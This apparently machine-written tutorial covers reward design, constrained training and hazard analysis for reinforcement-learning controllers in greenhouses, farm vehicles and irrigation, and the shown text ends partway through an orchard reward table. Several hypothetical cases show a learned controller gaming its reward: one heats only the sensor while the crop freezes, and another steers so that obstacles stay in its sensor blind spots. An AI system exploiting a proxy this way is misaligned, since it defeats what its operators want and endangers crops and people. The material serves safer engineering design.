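# Designing and auditing rewards for learned controllers in safety-critical physical systems

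## What a learned controller is and what the reward does

A learned controller is a control program, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. The usual training method is reinforcement learning. The program tries an action, receives a number called the reward that scores the result, and adjusts itself over many repetitions to increase the total reward. Research groups have trained controllers this way for greenhouses, irrigation, building heating and cooling, farm robots and road vehicles. The owners want a healthy crop or a safe machine, but training uses only the reward to judge the controller's actions, so an error in the reward leads to errors in how the greenhouse or vehicle runs.

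### The control loop and three ways to fill it

Every controller, learned or not, works inside a loop. Sensors measure a physical process, the controller computes an action from the measurements, actuators such as valves and motors carry out the action, the process responds, and the sensors measure again. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) uses a college building in British Columbia as its reference case. There, a sensor reads the temperature of the supply air, the controller sets an electronic valve, and the valve changes how much hot water runs through a heating coil in the air stream. Replacing the control program leaves the rest of the loop unchanged.

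The simplest controller is a set of fixed rules. *GreenLight-Gym* (van Laatum, van Henten and Boersma, 2024), a greenhouse simulator for reinforcement learning, includes a complete set for tomatoes. The heating comes on below 19.5 °C in the light period and below 16.5 °C in the dark period. The greenhouse receives extra CO2 in the light period when the concentration drops below 800 parts per million. The roof vents open at 5 °C above the target temperature or at 85% relative humidity, and the lamps are on from midnight to 18:00 unless the day is bright. A grower can read these rules in a minute and predict what the equipment will do, but the rules don't balance the cost of gas against the future tomato yield.

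Model predictive control (MPC) weighs the future effects of its actions, but computing time limits how far ahead it can look. The controller uses a mathematical model of the process. At each step it searches for the sequence of actions with the best predicted result over a fixed period, carries out only the first action, takes new measurements and searches again. The search can directly include limits on temperature or valve speed. *Improving greenhouse fruit-production control by integrating reinforcement learning* (van Laatum, Msaad and colleagues, 2026) used a tomato-greenhouse model with 27 state variables and searched only one hour ahead, although tomato fruit takes 40 to 60 days to develop.

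Reinforcement learning does most of its computing before the controller is put to work. Training produces a function that turns measurements into actions almost instantly. In *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) found that model predictive control (MPC) and reinforcement learning have nearly opposite strengths. MPC is quick to prepare and respects limits well, but it is slow to run. A learned controller runs quickly but is slow to train, has difficulty with hard limits, and may need retraining when the task or equipment changes. Its behaviour is hard to predict outside the conditions it was trained in. In the comparisons that Reiter and colleagues collected, most researchers with a known model reported that MPC did better, by under 4% of cost in two cases and 16% in a third. Some of the claims for reinforcement learning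 came from systems with poor models.

Engineers can also combine the methods. In the 2026 greenhouse study, a learned controller proposed a target state for the greenhouse one hour ahead, MPC searched for a better way of getting close to it, and the program used whichever plan scored higher. In 25 single-day simulations, with perfect forecasts of weather that was not in the training data, the combination scored 54% higher than the learned controller alone and 80% higher than MPC alone. *Calibration-First Reward-Component Auditing for Reinforcement Learning Control in Smart Greenhouses* (Bie, Xu and Wang, 2026) kept a rule-based controller in charge and let the neural network add only a small bounded correction to each of its actions. Where the learned program connects to the system matters for safety, because a program that only picks a temperature target leaves the old thermostat between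 itself and the boiler, while one that drives the valve directly bypasses the thermostat.

### State, action, reward, return

The *state* describes the system at one moment, with variables such as temperature, humidity and crop weight. Sensors capture part of it. An *action* is what the controller sets at one step. The *policy* maps what the controller observes to an action. In the 2026 study, the policy received five of the 27 state variables, along with the time, the weather and its own last settings. A *trajectory* is one recorded run of states and actions.

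The *reward* is the number for a single step. In both van Laatum studies it equals the value of the fruit added during the step, minus the cost of heat, CO2 and lighting, minus a penalty when temperature, humidity or CO2 leaves its permitted range. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a trajectory, often with later rewards counted for less. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

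$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right]$$

Here π is the policy, τ a trajectory that the policy produces, T the number of steps and r the reward at step t. E is the average over whatever varies between runs, which for a greenhouse is mainly the weather. The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1 and reduces later rewards more than earlier ones.

The discount factor, γ, determines how much later consequences count in training. In the 2026 study, van Laatum and colleagues used γ = 0.995 with five-minute steps. The rule of thumb 1/(1−γ) gives an effective horizon of 200 steps, or about 17 hours. A reward one day away keeps about 24% of its weight, and one 40 days away keeps about one part in 10²⁵. They accepted this because undiscounted returns over long periods make training unstable, and they describe the discounted sum as a surrogate for the profit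 they wanted to maximise. Crediting fruit as it grows, instead of at harvest, lets training account for some of the income that would otherwise be too distant to matter. Even so, the discounted sum differs from the grower's profit, even if nobody has made a mistake.

### Why training happens in simulators

Both policies in that study trained for four million steps, which at five minutes a step is 38 years of greenhouse operation. Liu, Choi and Liu (2025), in *Towards Fully Automated Decision-Making Systems for Greenhouse Control*, point to the same obstacle, because plants grow slowly, data are scarce, and the effect of a heating decision may take months to show. Training in a simulator is faster. *MILER* (2026) reports a driving policy that trained on a billion simulated samples, from more than two million episodes, in about 68 hours on one graphics processor. The developers then ran the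 policy on two real vehicles.

Mistakes in simulation also cause no physical damage. An untrained policy acts more or less at random, so few people would run one on a real tractor. *LeCropFollow* (2026) trained a crop-row robot in simulation, restarting the episode whenever the robot hit something. The simulated plants were cylinders, most of them green, spaced 0.75 metres apart. The developers then validated the robot in a real cornfield.

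Some researchers train on real equipment, but according to Reiter and colleagues most reinforcement learning methods still need a simulation model. The drawback is that a policy trained in simulation fits the simulator. *Current applications and potential future directions of reinforcement learning-based Digital Twins* (Goldenits, Mallinger and colleagues, 2024) names the accuracy of the modelled environment as a significant factor in whether results carry over to a farm.

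### A greenhouse and a tractor

The first running example is a greenhouse controller that follows the set-up of Bie and colleagues. Every 15 minutes it sets the pipe heating, CO2 dosing, roof vents, lamps, a blackout screen and a thermal screen that holds in warmth. Its errors waste energy and damage crops, but they build up over hours or weeks, so a grower who looks at the right instruments has time to step in.

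A driverless tractor, the second example, must correct its steering and speed many times a second, and its errors can kill. HSE, Britain's workplace-safety regulator, attributes eight deaths in the farming sector in 2025/26 to moving or overturning vehicles, and puts the sector's fatal injury rate at 21 times the all-industry average. These figures are not specific to driverless tractors, but the deaths illustrate the danger when something goes wrong with a farm vehicle near a person.

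U.S. Sugar runs five driverless tractors around the clock in Florida, with one operator overseeing several machines, according to Power Progress' *Sugar producer deploys autonomous tractor fleet* (2026). On John Deere's driverless 8R, six pairs of cameras feed a neural network that labels each pixel as ground, sky, tree and so on in about 100 milliseconds, as DTN's *Deere Uses Images for Autonomous Tech* (2023) describes. At 10 km/h, for example, the tractor would travel 28 centimetres in that time. BigDATAwire (2022) adds that Deere designed the machine to stop for anything it does not recognise. These accounts describe learned vision, but none mentions steering learned by maximising a reward.

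For that, we have to look to research robots. *Autonomous Navigation of 4WIS4WID Agricultural Field Mobile Robot using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a very simple steering reward of +1 for each step with a tracking error below a threshold and −1 otherwise. That was reasonable for a first feasibility test at constant speed in simulation, but the reward has no term for people, crushed plants or soft ground. The tractor example assumes that a policy trained on a more complete reward controls the steering and speed of a full-sized machine.

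### Proxies and reward gaming

The *true objective* is what the people responsible want from the system, whether or not anyone can measure it. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for it, such as tracking error for good driving. *Reward gaming*, also known as reward hacking or specification gaming, means raising the reward in ways that fail or harm the true objective.

In a hypothetical example, a grower wants to keep greenhouse plants at 18 °C or more through a winter night. The controller's reward uses one temperature sensor, which hangs beside a heating pipe. Each 15-minute step earns 1 point if the sensor shows at least 18 °C, minus a penalty for heating. Warming the whole greenhouse incurs a penalty of 0.5 points a step, so a ten-hour night of 40 steps returns 20 points. Short pulses of hot water warm only the pipe and the air around the sensor, with a penalty of 0.1 points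 a step, and return 36 points. Training therefore favours the pulses, which leave the plants at 13 °C. Every part of the system is working correctly, but the reward doesn't measure the temperature at the plants.

Training can find this trick only if the simulator contains the warm pocket. If the simulator instead treats the air as one well-mixed volume, the policy learns to warm all of the air. In the real greenhouse, the sensor beside the pipe then reads 18 °C, so the policy cuts the heat and still chills the crop. The damage is the same, but the cause is the *simulation gap*, the difference between the simulator and the real system.

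Real greenhouse rewards carry a similar risk. Van Laatum and colleagues warn in *GreenLight-Gym* that a reward based purely on profit could be high even in bad conditions, for instance when the model omits the harm that extreme humidity does to yield and quality. The later study's model has this omission because it does not link crop disease to yield, and the penalties on humidity, temperature and CO2 are meant to compensate. This case is on the border between gaming and the simulation gap, because the policy would be exploiting the reward through an omission in the simulator.

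It pays to separate the possible causes of a bad result, because each calls for a different repair.

| Failure | Typical sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Poor learning | The return stays low even in the simulator | Change the training |
| Reward gaming | The return is high, and an independent measure of the outcome is poor | Change the reward or the measurement behind it |
| Simulation gap | Results are good in the simulator and worse on the real system | Correct or vary the simulator |
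| Hardware fault | Behaviour changes when a part fails | Repair the part, and add fault detection |

In *Learning the Approach During the Short-loading Cycle Using Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the real Volvo wheel loader updated at about a tenth of the simulated rate, so the policy could make only one correction in the time it had made ten in training. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) discusses an obstacle detector that swept a laser scanner up and down. A fault in the nodding mechanism could disable the system, and no reward could have prevented such a fault.

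The signs in the table do not prove gaming. A temperature sensor stuck at 19 °C also produces a high return and a cold crop, and only checking the sensor distinguishes this fault from gaming. The return alone is weak evidence. Bie and colleagues observe that a small gain may come from a real crop response, a shifted setpoint, a shortcut in the use of screens, favourable weather or an artefact of scaling.

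### Meeting the requirements and still being wrong

Engineers check both whether a system meets its stated requirements, which is called *verification*, and whether those requirements match what people need when they use the system, which is called *validation*.

The contract for the greenhouse with the badly placed sensor might list three requirements. The sensor must show at least 18 °C for 95% of the night, gas use must stay below last year's, and the vents must stay shut while the heating runs. The pulsing controller can pass verification on all three while the crop stays cold, because the requirements rely on the same sensor as the reward. If someone thought to hang a second thermometer among the plants, it would reveal the problem in one night.

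*Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* describes an earlier autonomous tractor with blind spots beneath its forward sensors, at its sides and at its rear. Consider the requirement "stop for every obstacle the sensors detect" and a hypothetical reward that subtracts points for each stop because stops waste time. A policy whose turns happen to leave obstacles in the blind spots will stop less often and score higher. It will still meet the requirement, because the sensors don't detect those obstacles. The requirement itself is wrong, so more testing against it will not help. The farmer needs the tractor to stop for people whether or not the sensors detect them.

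### The order of the work

The work runs in the following order, though a bad result at any step can send the team back to the reward.

1. Divide the requirements among the reward, constraints (limits stated separately from the reward) and protection outside the learned controller. This produces a table with a place for every requirement.
2. Write the reward. The product is a formula in which each named term has a unit, a weight and a reason.
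3. Check the reward before training, by scoring good and bad trajectories by hand. A night with a warm sensor and cold plants belongs among them. The team gets a list of cases that the reward ranks wrongly.
4. Train, and watch for gaming. This leaves saved versions of the policy and a record of the return beside independent measures of the outcome.
5. Audit the trained controller, which yields a breakdown of how it earns its return and a comparison with the baseline controller, the existing rules or human settings it would replace.
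6. Test and verify it. The team obtains known failures, an estimate of how often failures occur and, for some properties, a mathematical proof under stated assumptions.
7. Build the protection for operation: a safety filter that replaces unsafe actions, and a simpler fallback controller that can take over.
8. Run field trials within stated operating limits, the conditions for which the controller has approval. These give measured results on the real system and a plan for monitoring it in use.
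9. Assemble the safety case, a structured argument, with the evidence from the earlier steps behind it, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

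## Dividing requirements among reward, constraints and separate protection

Designers have to assign every requirement to the reward, to a constraint, or to separate equipment that works even when the learned controller is wrong. They cannot assign a requirement that nobody wrote down, so they start by listing what could go wrong.

### Hazard analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed, suits learned controllers because it examines control actions as well as broken parts. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as an injury or a dead crop, and then the hazards, which are system states that would lead to a loss in bad enough conditions. Next they draw the control loop and look for ways each control action could create a hazard. An action may be missing when needed, harmful when taken, too early, too late, too short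 or too long. For each unsafe action, they look for causes and write a requirement to prevent it. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applies a similar checklist to software with learned parts and reports that language models were effective at working through it.

A neural network has no separate module for avoiding obstacles, which makes it hard to analyse part by part. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) instead divide the task into phases and test the policy in each one. Their example is a simulated delivery drone that must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. For the phase in which it flies past trees, they listed four unsafe actions: the drone fails to swerve, swerves with no tree in the way, swerves too late, or swerves too weakly. They attributed most of the observed failures to swerves of the wrong strength.

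The closest model for the tractor is *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026), which covers a driverless vehicle in a depot. The analysts asked what would happen if each function failed, did too much, did too little or worked only intermittently, and found eight hazards. They rated the risks separately for speeds below 10 mph, where the vehicle stops within 10 metres, and for 10 to 25 mph, where an impact may kill. They also separated depots that restrict pedestrians from depots that don't, and a field with a footpath belongs in the second group.

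### Operating limits

Hazard analysis also shows the conditions in which a controller must not run at all. Suppose a tractor's brakes take hold half a second after its cameras detect a person, then slow it by 2 metres per second every second. The tractor stops in 3.3 metres from 10 km/h, but needs 10.5 metres from 20 km/h. If the cameras reliably detect people up to 8 metres away, the tractor must stay below 17 km/h, and the limit is lower when dust shortens the cameras' range.

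A farm machine drives and works at the same time, so *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) describes the work process, such as threshing or seeding, as well as the surroundings. It also explains two ways of writing the domain's limits, both taken from a road-vehicle standard. A restrictive definition excludes unlisted conditions, and a permissive one allows them. The restrictive form is the better default for a learned controller, because nobody can predict how the controller will behave in conditions that were never considered.

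Tests can also set the limits, if they measure whether the requirements are met. In the obstacle test, the drone of Senczyszyn and colleagues succeeded every time in a light breeze, 95% of the time in wind of 4.5 metres per second and 55% at 9 metres per second. They concluded that it was safe to deploy in wind up to 4.5 metres per second, with obstacles like those in training. That limit looks generous, because it is based on how often the drone got past the tree rather than on how much distance it kept. Even in still air, the drone came closer to a single tree than the required 0.25 metres, although it didn't hit it.

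### A rule for allocation

Requirements the owner would trade against profit belong in the reward. A requirement with a limit that extra profit cannot justify exceeding becomes a constraint. Requirements that must hold even if learning fails go to a separate protective function.

A practical test is to ask the owner how much extra profit would make up for one more hour of the bad condition. If the owner can name a sum, the requirement can go into the reward. If the owner says that no sum would be enough after ten hours, that suggests a constraint. If it would be wrong to put a price on the condition at all, as with a person trapped under a tractor, the requirement needs separate protection.

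The tables below apply the rule to the two running examples. The entries and numbers are illustrations.

**Greenhouse**

| Harm | Control action that could cause it | Operating limit | Where the requirement goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasted gas | Heating with the vents open | Gas prices close to those in training | Reward, as a cost |
| Disease from damp air | Keeping the thermal screen closed too long | Weather like that in training | Constraint on hours above 90% humidity |
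| Crop lost to frost | Heating that is missing or stops too soon | Outdoor temperature above −10 °C | Constraint on hours below the band, and a separate frost thermostat |
| Worker overcome by CO2 | Dosing with people inside and the vents shut | No dosing in working hours | Separate gas alarm that closes the CO2 valve |

**Tractor**

| Harm | Control action that could cause it | Operating limit | Where the requirement goes |
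|---|---|---|---|
| Wasted fuel and time | Needless stops | Field shapes like those in training | Reward, as a cost |
| Crushed plants | Steering too late at the end of a row | Row spacing seen in training | Constraint on metres driven off the track |
| Overturning | Turning too fast on a slope | Slopes below 8 degrees | Separate speed cap that depends on the slope |
| Person struck | Braking that is missing, late or too short | 10 km/h, daylight, closed gates | Separate person detection and braking, and an emergency stop |

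Some requirements belong in both the reward and the separate protection. A tractor that relies only on the separate brake may keep driving toward people and stopping hard, so its reward also needs a collision penalty, and designers have to work out its size. The frost thermostat must have its own sensor among the plants. If it shares the controller's sensor beside the heating pipe, neither device will detect a cold night.

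The protection must also act before the harm it covers. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (Adam, Ye and colleagues, 2025) analyses a robot that treats strawberries with ultraviolet light, which injures eyes. The robot has lights and sounds to warn people, sensors to detect them, and finally bumpers and stop buttons. Adam and colleagues count anyone within 3 metres as injured. By that measure, a bumper can stop the robot from crushing someone but acts too late to protect their eyes. One failure, which they rated both critical and probable, is that the robot at the end of a row detects an approaching worker only when the worker is less than 3.6 metres away.

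Suitable protection may not be available ready-made. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* reports that the safety systems of existing industrial vehicles could not handle the variability of an orchard. Sensors also fail in ordinary ways. A hazard analysis of a driverless combine harvester in the *Proceedings of the 18th International Overture Workshop* (2021) lists an obscured camera and a weakened laser scanner as possible causes of hazards.

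### Penalties

The simplest way to discourage a violation is to subtract a penalty from the reward each time one occurs. In *Building HVAC Scheduling Using Reinforcement Learning via Neural Network Based Model Approximation*, Zhang, Kuppannagari and colleagues (2019) explain that a controller that learns without a model of the building needs such penalties because its training method cannot handle constraints. The energy cost and the comfort limits must therefore share one reward, and their relative weight needs careful tuning.

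An invented example illustrates the problem with that weight. Three greenhouse policies differ in the profit they earn in a season and the number of hours they spend outside the permitted climate band.

| Policy | Profit | Hours outside | Score, penalty 0.5 per hour | Score, penalty 1 per hour | Score, penalty 1, profits tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| B | 130 | 5 | 127.5 | **125** | 385 |
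| C | 150 | 40 | **130** | 110 | **410** |

A penalty of 0.5 selects C, which has 40 bad hours. Doubling the penalty selects B, but if tomato prices then rise and profits triple, retraining with the doubled penalty selects C again. A limit of 10 bad hours excludes C at any tomato price, so it doesn't need to be reset when prices change, as the penalty does.

Published work contains a similar case. *RL-Guided MPC for Autonomous Greenhouse Control* (Msaad, Harraway and McAllister, 2025) charged a lettuce controller €0.005 per square metre for each degree outside the temperature band at each 30-minute step. In July 2026, van Laatum and colleagues used the same coefficient for tomatoes, with five-minute steps. An hour at one degree outside the band therefore costs €0.01 per square metre in the earlier study and €0.06 in the later one, while heating costs scale with time in both. The sixfold rise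 may suit the different crop and model, but a reader who compared only the coefficients would miss it.

Penalties have an advantage when a limit is sometimes impossible to meet, because they still reward getting closer to it. The simulated tomato greenhouse has no active cooling, so on hot, bright days no controller can keep it below the upper limit of 25 °C. Msaad and colleagues give uncertainty as their reason for using penalties on the climate. For the equipment, they enforce the limits by clipping. The policy outputs a change to the previous setting, of at most a tenth of the full range, and the program clips the result to the equipment's limits, so the policy cannot break them whatever it learns.

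### The July 2026 greenhouse study

In the tomato study by van Laatum and colleagues, the reward is profit minus penalties for temperatures outside 10 to 25 °C, CO2 levels outside 400 to 1,600 parts per million and humidity above 90%. The scores used to compare controllers include the same penalties. In one-day simulations with 25 held-out weather trajectories, the combination of learning and one-hour model predictive control (MPC) scored 54% higher than learning alone and 80% higher than MPC alone.

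The combination scored 0.048 points per square metre a day higher than learning alone and 0.156 higher than MPC. Those differences match the percentages only if all three average scores were negative, at roughly −0.04 for the combination, −0.09 for learning alone and −0.20 for MPC. The percentage gain over learning alone therefore means that the combination brought a negative score about halfway to zero, not that the grower earned 50% more.

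About half of the gain over learning alone was economic, at €0.025 per square metre a day. Revenue stayed the same, while heating costs fell by 27% and lighting costs by 12%. The other half came from smaller penalties, mainly for humidity, and its size depends on the weights the researchers chose. MPC scored worse because its one-hour horizon is too short to account for the value of growth. Its fruit revenue was €0.063, against €0.222 for the combination.

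The learned policy came from a single training run, so the variation between runs is unknown. The study provides decent evidence that short-range planning can correct a learned policy's violations, but little evidence about a whole season.

### Constrained training

A constrained Markov decision process keeps the limit out of the reward. Each step produces a reward and also a cost, for example 1 for every hour outside the climate band. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return whose expected total cost is at most d:

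$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}c_t\right]\le d$$

Here c is the cost at step t, and the other symbols are defined as in the return. If the team wants the 10-hour limit to count actual hours over a season, it should set γ to 1 in the cost, since discounting would give later violations almost no weight.

The usual way to solve the problem is the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit into a penalty and lets training find the price. That price is the *multiplier*, λ:

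$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi)-d\bigr)$$

Training then repeats three steps.

1. Run the current policy and estimate its return and its cost.
2. Adjust the policy to raise the return minus λ times the cost.
3. Raise λ if the cost is above d and lower it if the cost is below, but never go below zero:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J_c(\pi)-d)\bigr)$$

The step size η sets how fast λ changes. In this example, each round picks whichever of the same three policies scores best at the current λ, with a limit of 10 hours and η = 0.01. At λ = 0, C scores best, and its 30 excess hours raise λ to 0.3. C is picked again and λ rises to 0.6, where B scores 127 and C scores 126. B is five hours under the limit, so picking it lowers λ to 0.55, where C scores best again. Picking C raises λ to 0.85, and B is then picked for six rounds as λ falls back to 0.55. The cycle then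 repeats, with C picked in one round out of every seven.

If profits triple and the team retrains, λ rises without manual retuning. However, the method never converges to B, and a team that stops training in the wrong round will install C.

### Limits on averages and on bad seasons

The step size does not cause the cycle. A policy that chooses at random, running C in one season out of seven and B in the other six, averages exactly 10 hours outside the band. It meets the limit and earns 132.9 on average, more than B's 130, so it is a better solution to the constrained problem. A real controller may reach the same average without randomizing, by keeping to the band in mild winters and abandoning it in hard ones. In either case, a grower can still have a 40-hour season while the average meets the limit.

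A *chance constraint* limits how often a bad outcome may happen. "At most 5% of seasons may exceed 10 hours" rules out the mix, which exceeds 10 hours in 14% of seasons. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the version that robots need, in which the whole trajectory must stay inside a safe set C with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$\mathbb{P}\bigl(s_t\in\mathcal{C}\ \text{for all } t\bigr)\ge 1-\delta$$

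A suitable limit on expected cost can guarantee a limit on the probability that a run contains an unsafe step, but the two limits are not equivalent. If each unsafe step costs 1, for instance, an expected cost of at most 0.05 means that at most 5% of runs contain an unsafe step. But a policy that takes 40 unsafe steps in one run out of 100, and none in the others, meets the 5% limit on unsafe runs while its expected cost is 0.4.

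Chance constraints don't account for how bad the bad runs are. Running C in one season out of 25 passes the 5% rule, and would still pass if C meant 400 hours. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. In the worst 10% of seasons under this policy, 40% are C and 60% are B, so the CVaR is 19 hours and the policy fails a 10-hour limit. Estimating CVaR takes a lot of data. The worst 10% of 25 test days is two or three days, too few for a dependable average.

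The strictest form of constraint is a limit at every step, which only policy A meets. This suits something like pipe pressure, where a single excursion is unacceptable, but the ordinary method handles it badly. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a single multiplier penalizes violations at the same rate in every state, and proposes a network of multipliers instead. Where the limit can't be met, as in the greenhouse without cooling, the multiplier keeps rising until the penalty outweighs everything else.

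### Ordered objectives and temporal logic

When people can rank their aims but cannot put a price or a number on them, they can use an *ordered* (or lexicographic) objective, which satisfies the most important aim first and uses the next one only to choose among the remaining options. Zhang and colleagues used something like this to control cooling in a simulated data centre. Their controller generated random sequences of actions, predicted their results, and chose the sequence with the highest reward among those predicted to stay within the limits. If none did, as might happen on a hot day, it chose the one with the smallest predicted violation, which is a sensible fallback.

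Ranking aims without a tolerance can give absurd results. If hours outside the band rank first, policy A wins and the grower gives up 30 units of profit to avoid five hours outside the band. If "never hit anyone" ranks above all other aims for a tractor, the top-ranked policy is to stay parked. A tolerance, such as treating all totals up to 10 hours as equal, makes policy B win again, but it requires choosing a number, which the ranking was meant to avoid. Ranking works best for a few aims that people already rank, each with an agreed level that counts as good enough.

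*Temporal logic* can express requirements about sequence and deadlines. For example, a grower may accept humidity above 90% if it falls below 85% within two hours. A limit on single steps cannot express this requirement. Neither can a limit on total hours above 90%, because ten short episodes may add up to the same total as one long one. In temporal logic, the requirement is "always, if humidity exceeds 90%, then within two hours humidity is below 85%". A similar requirement for the tractor might be "always, if a person is within 8 metres, then within two seconds the wheels have stopped".

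The logic can also express probabilities. Adam and colleagues wrote their injury requirement as a query for the probability that, at a given time, the robot is changing rows with a person within 3 metres. A program called a model checker computes this probability from a simplified model of the person, robot and sensors.

Training on such formulas is harder than writing them. A pass or fail at the end of a run provides little guidance for learning, so engineers often replace it with a measure of how close the run came to failing. The policy's inputs must also include how long the humidity has been high, because otherwise minute 5 looks the same as minute 115. For a plain climate band, the added complexity isn't worth it.

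### How well constrained training keeps its limits

The common methods often don't enforce constraints very well during training. Mestres and colleagues observe that these methods generally don't guarantee the limits while the policy is still learning. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies one reason. For a fixed policy with average cost c and limit d, the best multiplier λ minimises λ(d − c), so it is zero when c is below d and at its maximum when c is above d. The penalty therefore switches on only after the policy has broken the limit on average, and late cost estimates delay it further. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, also report unstable training near the limit and propose a penalty that starts before the policy reaches it. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement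 Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats adjusting the multiplier as a control problem and reduces the oscillation, though only in simulation so far.

These violations matter mainly to a team that trains on real equipment, because in a simulator they do no damage. Mestres and colleagues give a mathematical bound on their size. If the first policy is safe, then with high probability every later policy exceeds the limit by at most a certain margin. This margin shrinks as the team collects more runs per update and its estimates become less biased. The team can subtract the margin from the limit in advance.

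However, Mestres and colleagues' bound requires about 490 million runs per update for an illustrative network with 100,000 parameters, gradient terms no larger than 1, a sampling error of 0.1 and 99% confidence over 1,000 updates. They transferred policies trained with their method to a humanoid robot and a small drone without retraining, but they acknowledge that those experiments don't meet all of the theory's assumptions.

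Violations after training are more serious because by then the controller is running a real system. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight constrained-training algorithms on simulated diabetes patients. The policies recommended insulin doses and meals but could not observe some differences between patients, such as insulin sensitivity. Policies that kept within the safety limits for the training patients often broke them for new patients, across three types of diabetes treatment and three age groups.

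The expected cost in a constrained problem is an average over the training conditions, so the limit holds, at best, for those conditions. The greenhouse controller is trained on six years of Dutch weather, and next year's weather may be different. The cost signal can also be a poor proxy. If it counts cold hours using a sensor beside the heating pipe, the controller can meet the constraint while the plants freeze.

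Kwon and colleagues recovered much of the lost safety without retraining by adding a filter that predicted each patient's glucose and steered the policy away from dangerous recommendations. The filter raised the time in the healthy range by 13 to 14% for two of the stronger algorithms.

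## Writing the reward: by hand, from human preferences or with a language model

Once designers have decided which requirements belong in the reward, engineers can write the formula by hand, fit it to people's choices or demonstrations, or have a language model write it as code. They usually start by writing it by hand, and the other methods still require the same decisions.

### Writing a reward by hand

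The procedure has five steps, shown here for an irrigated orchard.

1. **List the outcomes and who bears them.** The grower gains from fruit and pays for water and for the electricity to pump it. Heavy watering also washes nitrate from fertilizer into the groundwater, which harms people who drink from nearby wells. The grower's bills don't include that harm.
2. **Measure outcomes instead of methods.** A reward for keeping soil moisture between 25% and 30% assumes that this is always the best way to grow fruit. The controller will then keep the soil wet even in weeks when drier trees would do as well.
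3. **Choose a common unit.** Money works where people can defend the price, because anyone can check it against a bill.
4. **Set the weights.** Each weight converts a measurement into the common unit. For nitrate, it might be what the water company pays to remove a kilogram. If the law sets a maximum, nitrate also needs a constraint.
5. **Fix the time step, the discount factor and the rules for ending an episode.** Costs should be per hour rather than per step, so that a shorter step doesn't multiply them. The discount factor needs converting too, since 0.99 per day is about 0.9996 per hour.

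Published rewards contain mistakes at several of these steps. *NDRL* (Xu and He, 2025) trained a controller for simulated cotton with a reward based on yield, plus a bonus for applying more water or nitrogen than average when the crop is under stress and a penalty for doing so when it isn't. In the printed formula, if the crop is short of water but has enough nitrogen, a large irrigation triggers both the bonus and the penalty, and they cancel. The simulated yield was still 4.7% above the best baseline, perhaps because yield dominates the reward.

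Reward terms with equal weights can have very unequal effects on the score. *Optimizing Nitrogen Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Crop Simulations* (Wu, Tao and colleagues, 2022) gives a kilogram of maize plant, a kilogram of fertilizer and a kilogram of leached nitrate the same weight of 0.1. The controller therefore gains by leaching another kilogram of nitrate whenever that adds more than a kilogram of plant. In the Florida simulation, the trained policy lost 33 kg of nitrate per hectare, which took only 3.3 points off a score of about 620. The best-scoring standard practice lost 97 kg. Because the nitrate penalty was so small, the trained policy's lower loss was probably a by-product of using half as much fertilizer.

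The same reward has a penalty for heavy fertilizer use. On each day with an application, the penalty equals the total nitrogen applied so far minus a threshold. When the total is below the threshold, the penalty is negative, so subtracting it rewards the controller for fertilizing. The published scores add up only if the penalty was zero below the threshold, so the error is probably in the printed formula and not in the program. Anyone who rebuilt the controller from the paper would train it with the wrong formula.

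A reward function can favor crashing if a crash ends the episode. Suppose a car loses one point for each second it stands still and 500 points for a collision, which ends the episode. If an obstacle blocks the road for more than 500 seconds, driving into it scores better than waiting. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning in the Context of Autonomous Driving*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) describe this conflict between progress and safety. They also found that many rewards penalize a minor scrape as much as hitting a pedestrian at speed, and that nine of the publications they reviewed left out comfort.

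Readers often can't find such problems because publications leave out the necessary details. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) closely examined ten driving publications and found that only one fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode.

### An orchard irrigation reward

Here is a complete reward for the orchard. All the numbers are illustrations, per hectare:

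$$r_t=-1.00\,I_t-0.80\,I_t-5\,L_t+\begin{cases}300\,Y & \text{on the harvest day}\\ 0 & \text{on other days}\end{cases}$$

I is the irrigation on day t in millimetres, L is the nitrate washed below the roots in kilograms, and Y is the harvest in tonnes. The first term is the water charge in euros and the second is the cost of pumping. Each kilogram of nitrate washed below the roots costs €5, and fruit earns €300 per tonne after picking. The time step is one day, rewards are not discounted (γ = 1), and the episode runs until a fixed harvest date even if the trees die. If the episode ended when the trees died, the controller could avoid later water charges by killing them early.

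The two right-hand columns of the next table show what happens if the designers forget a term.

| Policy | Water | Fruit | Nitrate lost | Full reward | No nitrate term | No pumping term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 300 mm | 36 t | 10 kg | 10,210 | 10,260 | 10,450 |
| Moderate | 450 mm | 40 t | 20 kg | **11,090** | 11,190 | 11,450 |
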